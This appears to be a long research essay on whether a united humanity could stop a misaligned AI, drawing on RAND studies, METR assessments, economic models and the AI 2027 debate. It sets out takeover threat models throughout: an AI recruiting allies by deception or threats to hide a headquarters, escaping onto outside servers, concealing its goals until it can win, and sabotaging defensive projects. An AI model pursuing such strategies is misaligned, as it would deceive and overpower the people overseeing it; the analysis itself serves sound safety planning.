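Suppose that each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of helping the AI, knowingly or not, and that any one of them could meet its whole need. If 200 companies supply a resource, the chance that at least one helps is 98 per cent. For a resource with only five suppliers, it is just under 10 per cent. An AI that needs both resources has about a 9 per cent chance of getting them. If rivalry raises each supplier's chance of helping to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five helps rises to 41 per cent. These figures assume that the suppliers decide independently.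 Even a small group would be unsafe if a single deception worked on all of them.

Rivalry could make it more likely that someone gives an AI the resources it needs. A government losing a war or an arms race might accept an AI's help, as Tlaxcala accepted Cortés's. It might also suspect that a rival's warning about a dangerous AI was a trick to make it shut down its own data centres. A company that stops renting out computers loses customers to competitors that don't. Unity would reduce all three risks, especially if the main powers promised to protect and compensate whoever cut the AI off.

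In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky describes how AIs might survive an attempt to shut down the main server sites. They would need an "AI headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories and make plans in safety. They might recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment after a takeover. These allies would rent or buy the property in their own names, so the authorities would see only an ordinary business. Alternatively, AIs could use the servers of the company that runs them while appearing to do their normal work, or make a deal with a government.

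A headquarters could then earn money and expand. Karnofsky expects it might gain enough allies and destructive power to make people hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today. Its activities might look suspicious without revealing how dangerous it was. The AIs could also spread over several sites.

The comparison with small countries can also support the opposite conclusion. Some of them are safe mainly because larger powers would object to an invasion. If all the major powers saw an AI's headquarters as a threat, the AI would have to deter them with its own weapons, which it would not have at first. The headquarters would be much safer inside a major power that refused foreign inspections. A lone sympathiser might therefore be enough to hide a small AI, but a rapidly growing one would need a host that others were unwilling or unable to challenge.

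An AI can use computers without their owners' consent. Rep. Lieu's office recounts in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) how OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were loose on the internet for four days. On the way, they used exposed logins to get into at least four publicly available services. Better security would have stopped this, but appeals to loyalty would not have, since nobody at those services had chosen to help. An international agreement could require better security of everyone with enough computers to matter.

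### Three ways to stop an AI everywhere

If an AI has already spread to computers around the world, withholding resources from it becomes much more destructive. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three measures against an AI that poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose measures that might work worldwide and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice.

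One option is to explode nuclear warheads in space, sending electromagnetic pulses to the ground to damage electronics. By Vermeer's estimate, each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Iceland, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, the effect on computers is highly uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it about tenfold, and large data centres may be similarly well shielded. The attack might do more damage to power grids, which people also depend on. It would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate.

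Shutting down the internet could stop an AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The companies that run the main networks could do this by no longer telling one another how to route traffic, but the United States would need control of nearly all of them at once, and most are probably based abroad. The United States has more influence over the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers have headquarters in the United States, and the others are based in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day without those servers, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

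Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the few exchange points that carry a disproportionate share of the traffic would cause great disruption, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some data. Vermeer considers it impossible to disconnect the whole internet physically in time to be useful. All these shutdowns would also interrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. None would remove the AI from the machines it already occupied, and people would have to find it without using the internet.

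Vermeer's third measure is to fight the AI with specialised AI tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Such a tool could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. But the tool might need so much independence to win that people would lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, though they are still highly speculative.

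Some of these obstacles come from acting alone, and others would remain even if every government agreed.

| Measure | Obstacles that unity could remove | Obstacles that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear retaliation by states that mistake it for an attack | Shielded buildings, the number of warheads, damage to power grids |
| Internet shutdown | Lack of control over foreign networks and cables | Alternative routes, disruption of essential services |
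| Specialised AI | Owners who refuse to let it onto their computers | Doubts about whether it would win and whether people could control it |

Unity would help most with shutting down the internet and least with the electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer leaves out local steps, such as cutting the power to data centres, because no single country could take them everywhere. A coalition could, with each government acting on its own territory, and these steps would do far less harm than 150 nuclear explosions. The study is discouraging about what one country could do alone, but Vermeer concludes that plans made with partners before a crisis could allow fast local and national responses. The study also considers a late stage, when the AI may be able to function without human maintainers, but switching it off may not be simple even earlier. AI companies are building kill switches, but researchers don't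 know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, Axios reports.

### When an AI would trade and when it would take

People might not have to cut an AI off completely if the threat of doing so made it behave. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) works out when this threat would be effective. Thompson assumes an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it.

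In the simplest version, people are still strong enough to punish the AI, for instance by taking back the zinc and limiting its electricity. They lose C by punishing a theft and H by leaving it unpunished. If C is less than H, they will punish a theft, and the AI expects this, so it buys the zinc because it would rather pay than be punished. If C is greater than H, the AI expects no punishment and steals the zinc.

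Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish. If several such AIs control different territories, people can flee from one that takes too much, and a patient AI will take less in order to keep them. If a single AI rules everywhere, nobody can flee, but it still loses by taking everything, because people then have no reason to produce as much the next year. Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets every year if it only taxes people. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The AI prefers to tax if

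δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, the condition becomes 80δ ≥ 40, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a digital AI that can back itself up to be very patient. Some researchers suggest designing AIs to care only about the short term as a safety measure, but this could therefore make a powerful AI more destructive.

In the bleakest version, the AI is too strong to punish and has only one chance to deal with people. They are protected because the AI can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced, and they produce only what they need to live, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. The AI can then ignore them or pay them in advance to produce more. Suppose that buying the zinc is worth 40 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 30. The AI pays first and gets the zinc later, so it multiplies 40 by a discount factor β. It pays if 40β is at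 least 30, so β must be at least 0.75. If the AI is less patient than that, it leaves people alone and they stay poor.

Thompson treats "the humans" as a single player throughout, and punishment depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that a theft costs ten states 10 each, or 100 in total, and that punishing the AI costs 40. A united humanity would punish it, but no state acting alone would pay 40 to save 10. Five states could pay 8 each and all gain, provided that none of them left the others to pay. Producing less would not require people to organise, because a miner who expects to lose the whole surplus has no reason to dig it up, whatever other miners do. If the AI offers to pay, however, competing miners will drive down the price, whereas a united humanity could hold out for more.

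This protection covers only future output, but the chips, power stations and data centres an early AI needs already exist. An AI that could threaten people might also force them to produce. Thompson replies that a patient slave-owner would feed and educate its slaves as long as this raised their output. People would survive under such an AI, or under one that taxed them, but either AI would still have taken over the world.

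Trade can also make the danger worse. In Thompson's model, buying zinc is the peaceful alternative to stealing it and doesn't make the AI any stronger. A real misaligned AI could use honest purchases to build the robots that would make people unnecessary. Thompson argues that even then it might leave some work to people, because its own processing power would have better uses. But if the AI could get more from the land or electricity people use than from trading with them, it might not find them worth keeping alive.

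### Customers, robots and self-replicating factories

A patient AI might never face a boycott, because customers would give it what it needs. In Karnofsky's appendix, businesses adopt AIs because doing so is profitable, involve them in high-level decisions and perhaps let them operate cars, robots and military drones. The world keeps using them despite a few incidents. Every customer then hosts the AI, though no one has been bribed or has betrayed humanity. Withholding resources at this stage would mean giving up a useful product because of what it might do later, and a company that did so alone would lose business to its rivals.

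Robots could then end AI's dependence on humans. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its power supply and buildings, mine quartz, make chips and build new data centres. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten, because companies will automate each step as soon as they can. In the discussion with her, Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His best guess is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

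Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks that today's humanoid robots mainly lack good enough software, which AI progress could supply quickly. Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, and expects frequent breakdowns to make them too expensive. He points to small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but still haven't.

If factories made 10,000 capable robots this year and doubled production every year, the total would pass 100 million in the fourteenth year. If production doubled every six months, that would take about seven years. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. On that estimate, people would have years to withhold something important, but only if they noticed the danger and agreed to act while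 customers were still eager to buy.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much faster route that needs few robots. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee's review of their book in Understanding AI, quotes them describing trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood". They argue that an AI that understood biochemistry well enough could design living factories for its own purposes, and guess that it would need less than a week to work out how DNA produces living things. Such factories could feed and copy themselves, so an AI might need only a laboratory to make the first one.

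Lee replies that their own account of AI counts against this. They say that engineers grow AI systems without understanding them, and that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Lee thinks living things are also too complex for anyone to predict fully, even a superintelligence. It would have to test its designs, and experiments take time and often fail. They also take resources, and a rogue AI would have fewer of these than governments and large companies. The physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb needed the American government to enrich the uranium, and political leaders kept control of the bomb.

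Trees prove that self-replicating factories are possible, but not that anyone could design a new kind quickly. Lee's point makes a takeover within weeks less likely, and it gives people another resource to withhold, because experiments need laboratories and materials. But it does not show that the work would fail. Cotra thinks it is hard to rule out that superintelligent systems in a data centre could develop tiny self-replicating machines by directing people and robots in laboratory research. The experiments would not have to be secret, either. A drug company might willingly run many of them if the AI's suggestions also produced medicines.

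*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post on how an AI could replace people, estimates that the AI's robots and factories would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. The post names chip factories as the main difficulty. An AI could hardly hide construction on that scale, but it might not have to if investors were paying for the factories and governments were competing to attract them.

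Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could rule the world while they still depended on people for important physical work. Medieval lords depended on their serfs' harvests, but the serfs could rarely use that dependence to their advantage. Workers can use an AI's dependence on them only while they are free to stop working, so they would have to act before it gained the means to coerce them.

Cotra also expects a period in which people still do a few scattered jobs and nobody knows how hard they would be to replace. She wants researchers to map every step of AI production and track how many people it needs. Without that count, governments might rely on a boycott as an emergency measure and discover too late that the AI could manage without human workers.

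## The time between detection and decisive advantage

An AI may not depend on miners and technicians for long. The second reply to the argument that a united humanity would lose is that unity may matter only before the AI has a decisive advantage, during the period when it is already dangerous and people could notice it. People could stop the AI during this period only if the period lasted long enough and they knew it had begun.

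### How much time unity buys

Let S be humanity's united strength, so that under Lanchester's square law k equal groups fighting separately have only S/k between them. Let the AI's strength start at A₀ and double every T. After a time t it has grown to A₀ × 2^(t/T). The AI can beat the groups one after another once its strength reaches S/k, and can beat them all together once it reaches S. To get from one point to the other it must grow by a factor of k, which takes

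delay = T log₂ k.

For five groups, log₂ k is about 2.3, so uniting delays the AI's victory by 2.3 doublings. If the powers are unequal, u replaces k. In the earlier example of two large powers and a smaller rest of the world, u was about 2.8, so the delay is about 1.5 doublings.

| AI's strength doubles every | Delay from uniting five equal groups | Delay from uniting two large powers and the rest |
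|---|---|---|
| Week | 16 days | 10 days |
| Month | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Four months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Year | 28 months | 18 months |

The speed of takeoff therefore determines how much time unity gains. If the AI's strength doubles yearly, the same alliance gains more than two years, which might be enough to negotiate inspections and carry them out. If it doubles weekly, the alliance gains a little over two weeks, which is about enough time to arrange a summit.

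How long to wait for a reluctant ally also depends on how fast the AI is growing. If four of five equal groups unite and the fifth stays out, the five groups' total strength is 4² + 1² = 17, compared with 5² = 25 for a complete alliance. An AI whose strength doubles monthly grows by that ratio in 17 days. If persuading the fifth group would take longer, the other four should act without it. If the AI's strength doubled yearly, they could spend more than six months on persuasion.

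The formula assumes that the AI grows at a steady rate and humanity does not grow. If the AI's strength doubles every six months and humanity's doubles every year, the ratio between them doubles once a year, and uniting five groups gains 28 months instead of 14. But an AI that improves itself may grow at an increasing rate. If its first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, uniting the groups gains 19 months instead of 28. Strength here is measured under the square law, so an AI that doubles its number of units every year quadruples its strength, which halves the delay.

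### Blaming the wrong attacker

People can use this time only if they know what they are fighting. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 participants, 7 had held or still held such posts, 10 were other current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

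In the first stage of the game, a huge cyberattack hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The officials did not learn until a week later that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

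The participants' choice of response depended on whom they blamed, and above all it changed what they wanted from China.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
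| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, together with China | Necessary partner |

Participants considered these responses incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. They were also unsure whether more attacks would follow, which pushed them towards more aggressive measures and made it harder to wait for better evidence when they most needed it.

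Rivalry makes a state more likely to blame its rival for an AI's attack, even if nobody plants false evidence. Imagine that China and a rogue AI are the only suspects, and that the traces of an attack are four times as likely if the AI did it. Officials who initially thought China was nine times as likely as the AI to be the culprit would still put the chance that it was China at 69 per cent. Officials who initially thought China was twice as likely would put it at 33 per cent. The first group would mobilise against China, while the second would call Beijing.

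If investigators take three weeks to reach the wrong conclusion and governments need six more to undo the resulting mobilisation, they have lost nine weeks of the time they had to respond. That is nearly all the time that uniting five groups would have gained with monthly doubling, but less than a tenth of it with yearly doubling. A Chinese government that had just watched American forces move towards Taiwan would also have good reason to doubt a new story about a rogue AI.

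Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can take these steps while still investigating. In all four runs, participants also wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. In one run they pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so even governments that wanted to cooperate might have no safe way to talk.

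But participants also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. Beijing might see such measures as preparations for an attack. Nobody in the exercise played the Chinese government, so the results show how an American administration might divide its attention, but not whether China would have accepted an offer to work together. They also do not show how long attribution takes, because the organisers supplied the answer at the start of the second stage. By then the agents had spread so far that many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Correct attribution may therefore have come too late in the scenario, although a real AI might spread more slowly.

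### How fast AI research is accelerating

The best recent evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

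Their main measure, an index that combines scores on many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. This could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the evaluators found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

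In the delay formula, doubling the pace of progress halves T, and so halves the time that unity gains. If an AI's strength would have doubled yearly at the old pace, uniting five groups would now gain 14 months instead of 28. It would gain 21 months if progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, METR's lower figure, and 9 months if it were 3 times as fast, the higher figure. These conversions are rough because nobody knows how test scores translate into the ability to win a conflict.

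Abilities that matter for a takeover may lag behind those that are easy to test. METR also measures how long people need for the tasks that AI can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this time doubled every four months in the original measurements. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended work. When models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Planning against governments is closer to this kind of work than to coding, since nobody can check a strategy automatically. But coding and research skills may be enough to build a successor that has the missing abilities.

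The assessment led forecasters at the AI Futures Project to bring their dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the probability of so large an effect below 4 per cent. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened in 2027, less than a year would separate them, which is close to a fast takeoff.

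An early takeoff need not be a fast one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. That would require better AI to add enough research labour, and the labour to speed up research enough, for each round of improvement to be quicker than the last. A doubling of research speed without a bottleneck rules out the view that a shortage of computers for experiments already holds research back severely, but such a shortage could still appear later. The difference between an early takeoff and a fast one matters for unity because governments would have less time to prepare for the first and less time to respond to the second.

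The investigation also shows how competition limits what people know about the window. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". This reason was legitimate, since publishing research methods could shorten the window. But a government outside the United States has to judge the speed of takeoff from the remaining evidence. A confidential channel between the main powers could help only if they trusted one another not to use what they learned to catch up.

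### Gradual progress and large leads

A slow takeoff gives people more time to react, but someone could still get too far ahead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but go ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He guessed, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 per cent chance of defeating the entire world of 1910. At ten to a hundred times the speed, a thirty-year lead would shrink to between three years and about four months. Even in this kind of takeoff, he thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

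To explain how a project could get so far ahead, Kokotajlo imagined several projects that each publish some ideas and keep others secret. Every project can use the published ideas, so the one with the largest number of secret ideas leads, even if its rivals together discover far more. Its lead grows as long as it makes discoveries slightly faster than any single rival. He thought a project could live on investors' money for years without having to sell its secrets, and that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research did.

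He later acknowledged ["a big mistake"](Kokotajlo) in the argument and concluded nearly the opposite, that a takeoff with many participants makes a decisive advantage unlikely.

When many projects publish their work, the leader is ahead by less time, even as its secrets accumulate. If three projects make 10, 9 and 8 discoveries a year and keep half of them secret, then after two years the leader has 10 secret discoveries, while the three projects together publish 13.5 a year. A newcomer who can use only published work is therefore about nine months behind. With thirty projects of the same sizes, the world would publish 135 discoveries a year, and the leader's 10 secrets would put it less than a month ahead.

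Unity would shorten it further. If the two smaller projects in the example shared their secrets, they would have 17 against the leader's 10. Kokotajlo doubted in 2019 that such coalitions would be easy to form, because AI research depends on a few gifted people talking face to face. He also pointed out that a successful coalition is a project that could gain a decisive advantage. If its AI were misaligned, the coalition would have given the lead to the kind of AI it was supposed to guard against.

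The thirty-year comparison still holds despite the mistake, because it concerns how much a lead would matter, not how a project would get one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. Six months would correspond to thirty years only if progress were sixty times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. The lead also may not last. Kokotajlo and the other forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

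Economic growth offers another route to a lasting lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, describes a leader whose early advantage in AI feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more computers. In a simplified form of Sytsma's model, x is the gap between two blocs in the quality of their AI and z the gap in how widely they use it:

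dx/dt = −ax + bz and dz/dt = rx − cz.

Here a and c measure how fast the follower catches up, while b and r measure how strongly each gap widens the other. Both gaps eventually grow if br is greater than ac. With a and c at 0.2 a year, the follower catches up if b and r are 0.1. If b and r are 0.3, the gaps eventually double about every seven years, even though neither would grow by itself.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found that the follower caught up in some, while in others a modest lead turned into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion was enough to produce dominance but was not necessary. The follower's best chance of preventing dominance was to act while the gap was small. Later action could still work against a lead that came from investment and wide use, but it rarely stopped an intelligence explosion.

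The study covers competing economies and leaves out loss of control, so it offers little direct evidence about an AI's chances against humanity. But a misaligned AI that gained control of the leading bloc would also gain its economic advantage. Other countries might see only a rival's rapid growth, with no attack to unite against, and by the time the danger was obvious, they might no longer have the resources to resist.

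### Whether the AI would wait

People can't use the window if they don't notice it, and a misaligned AI has reason to hide its goals until it is sure of winning. The delay formula strengthens this objection, because the time people gain by uniting is also the time an AI must wait to make their unity irrelevant. If its strength doubled monthly, an AI that could already defeat five divided groups would need to stay hidden for only ten more weeks before it could defeat them united.

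Sotala points out that waiting is risky for the AI too, because a rival AI may move first. The rival could be the AI's own successor, since companies regularly replace their models. An AI might also have a smaller aim than ruling the world, such as gaining more freedom to act or protecting itself from stronger AIs, and could pursue it long before it was able to defeat humanity.

How much these risks matter depends on the speed of takeoff. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of defeating a divided world now, but could wait until it has a 95 per cent chance against a united one. Each year there is a 50 per cent chance that its developers discover its goals or replace it with a safe model. With monthly doubling, the AI has to wait ten weeks and has an 87 per cent chance of lasting that long, which gives it an 83 per cent chance of success overall, so it waits. With yearly doubling, it has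 to wait 28 months and has only a 20 per cent chance of lasting. Its overall chance of success if it waits is then 19 per cent, so it does better to attack at once. A fast takeoff therefore shortens the window and makes it easier for an AI to hide throughout it.

Visible unity could lead an AI to wait. If the main powers had already united, the AI's chance of winning an immediate attack might be only 5 per cent, and it would wait even in the slow takeoff. People would avoid the early attack but lose the warning it would have given. In this example they still gain, because the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being found or replaced before it is ready. They would not gain if its replacement were also misaligned.

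Early attacks by weaker AIs might alert people to stronger ones that are still hiding. But Sotala warns that a failed attack could throw the world into turmoil and make long-term planning and cooperation harder, which would help the next AI. Such an attack would be more likely to unite states if they blamed the AI rather than one another.

People can also act before an attack, because they can measure what AI systems are able to do without knowing what those systems want. The main powers could agree in advance to stop development when a model reached a certain level of ability. Such an agreement would require prompt and reliable measurements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early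 warning threshold. METR published that judgement sixteen weeks later. With yearly doubling, the delay would have used up about a seventh of the time that uniting five groups could gain, and with monthly doubling it would have used up all of it. The full title of another METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

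## Joint defences and AI systems on the human side

The third reply to the argument that a united humanity would lose is that states could strengthen the world's defences before an attack. Since an advantage is relative to the opponent, better defences against disease, hacking and deception could keep an AI's advantage from becoming decisive. On this view, rivalry does much of its harm years before any fighting, because states that distrust one another withhold the information and tools needed for a common defence.

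### Buterin's objection to AI 2027

Much of the debate concerns "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In 2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

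In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in the AI 2027 scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and even ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

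How long an AI would take to catch up with the rest of the world depends heavily on how fast the rest of the world grows stronger. Suppose an AI starts with a tenth of the strength of the rest of the world and doubles its strength every year. If the rest of the world gets no stronger, the AI catches up in a little over three years. If the rest of the world grows stronger by half each year, catching up takes eight years. If it also doubles its strength every year, the AI never catches up.

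Buterin does not expect defences to give people a clean victory, and thinks a war fought with engineered diseases would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But an already powerful AI might not attack if even partial failure was likely. Defences could therefore be worth building even if they could not save everyone.

### Disease

Buterin estimates that better air in buildings could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, tests that show within hours whether someone is infected by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. One case of measles infects roughly 12 to 18 people where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would reduce that to one or less, and outbreaks would die out. But Buterin's full range is 10 to 20, and with a tenfold cut each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, so measles would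 keep spreading. An engineered disease might be more contagious still. Buterin also admits that these measures would not stop mosquito-sized drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules.

A country can install air filters that protect the people in a building whatever other countries do. Detecting a new germ depends more on other states. It is close to a best-shot good, because a single discovery can protect everyone who hears about it. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a silent germ in its first month. If they share what they find, there is an 89 per cent chance that all of them will know, compared with 20 per cent for each country if they don't share.

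Sharing also has to be quick. If infections double every three days, a government that stays silent for two weeks lets them grow about 25-fold. In May 2025 countries adopted a Pandemic Agreement that the World Health Organization (WHO) describes as legally binding. But they have not finished its annex on sharing dangerous germs and their genetic sequences, and now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September governments still disagreed about what a country must do when it detects such a germ and which laboratories and databases should take part.

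The annex is also meant to give countries fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that result from sharing. A country with a valuable sample therefore has a reason to settle the terms before sharing it. If it suspects a rival of developing biological weapons, it has another reason to hold back. The delay came even though delegates described the September talks as calm, which suggests that states may not share much in a crisis.

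### Software

Buterin thinks that software security will eventually favour the defender, which is more optimistic than the usual view among experts. If only an attacker had a superintelligent tool for finding flaws, they would find many at first. Once such tools are widely available, developers can run them on every new version before releasing it, which leaves attackers little to find. AI could also help prove mathematically that important programs do what they should. Buterin expects some flaws to remain where a program's purpose is hard to state or nobody cares much about its security, but neither condition should apply to systems that keep people alive.

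Buterin also argues that secure code is possible. In the scenario, 100 million superintelligent copies think 2,400 times as fast as a person, and if they could not write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario assumes. This is a good argument about what is technically possible, but it does not establish that those copies would be working for the defenders.

A government can check and replace the software that runs its own power grid, but it still depends on other countries because they use many of the same programs and chips, so a flaw that one of them finds probably exists in all of them. Intelligence agencies often keep such flaws secret so that they can use them against rivals. Suppose five powers each know of 20 different flaws in the same program. If all five report theirs to its maker, they can all be protected from 100 flaws. If each protects only its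 own computers, it remains exposed to the 80 that the others know about, and an AI can use any of those it finds. A government that reports a flaw loses a way into its rivals' networks, so it has little reason to go first.

Hardware may be an easier place to start. Buterin wants factories to make critical chips in ways that let others verify them, and says much of the same technology could help inspectors check compliance with a treaty on advanced AI hardware.

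### Public information

Defences are useless if an AI can persuade people not to use them. Buterin recommends more varied information networks, so that no one can control them all, and AI on people's own devices that works only for them. An early example is a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable. Equipping everyone would take a long time, but Buterin thinks it could be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and company staff who make the crucial decisions.

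Most of this can be done within one country. Cooperation between states becomes important when an AI tells different governments different stories, since they would have to compare what they were told to notice. But a state that runs covert propaganda abroad has reason not to help its targets recognise it. Trust in the tools is also a problem. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that American leaders would accept an analyser from DeepCent, the scenario's leading Chinese company, and thinks they would be right to refuse.

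In the same discussion, Yudkowsky questions whether defences appear in time even without such rivalry. He asks why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before those delusions became a problem. One example doesn't prove that defence always lags, but it is a reason not to assume that somebody will build a defence just because it has become possible.

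### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in "AI 2027". He disagrees about who would do the preparing. He imagines that during 2028 the leading AI companies buy, join with or outcompete their competitors. Almost all new technology then comes from the AIs of two companies, DeepCent and its American rival OpenBrain. Since these AIs are misaligned, they have strong reason to sabotage a defence that would stop them.

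The most serious objection to Buterin's argument is that people may not control the systems that produce their defences. In Kokotajlo's account, the rest of the world also advances rapidly in medicine and industry, but people no longer control the systems behind that progress. People could not rely on a device that protects against every infection if the attacker had designed it.

Sabotage might give the AIs away, though. Tom Davidson suggests asking an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own 50. If the experts think of an excellent idea that the AI left out, its developers have some evidence that it is holding back, and they can train it not to. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the few that would stop it. People disagree about priorities all the time, so the gaps would not prove bad intent. Lukas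 Finnveden objects that pressure from a whole company would have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo agrees, but he imagines a company where the leaders trust their AI and only a few junior employees are suspicious. Davidson's test therefore helps most if people use it before they come to trust the AI.

The other way to avoid relying on a misaligned AI is to have a loyal one. Kokotajlo thinks loyal AIs six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but at least one of them would have to build a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work to delay that company by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lag is tolerable, since building infrastructure takes years. The two estimates may fit different kinds of attack, because six months could be decisive in a hacking contest but matter less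 in an attack that depends on building factories.

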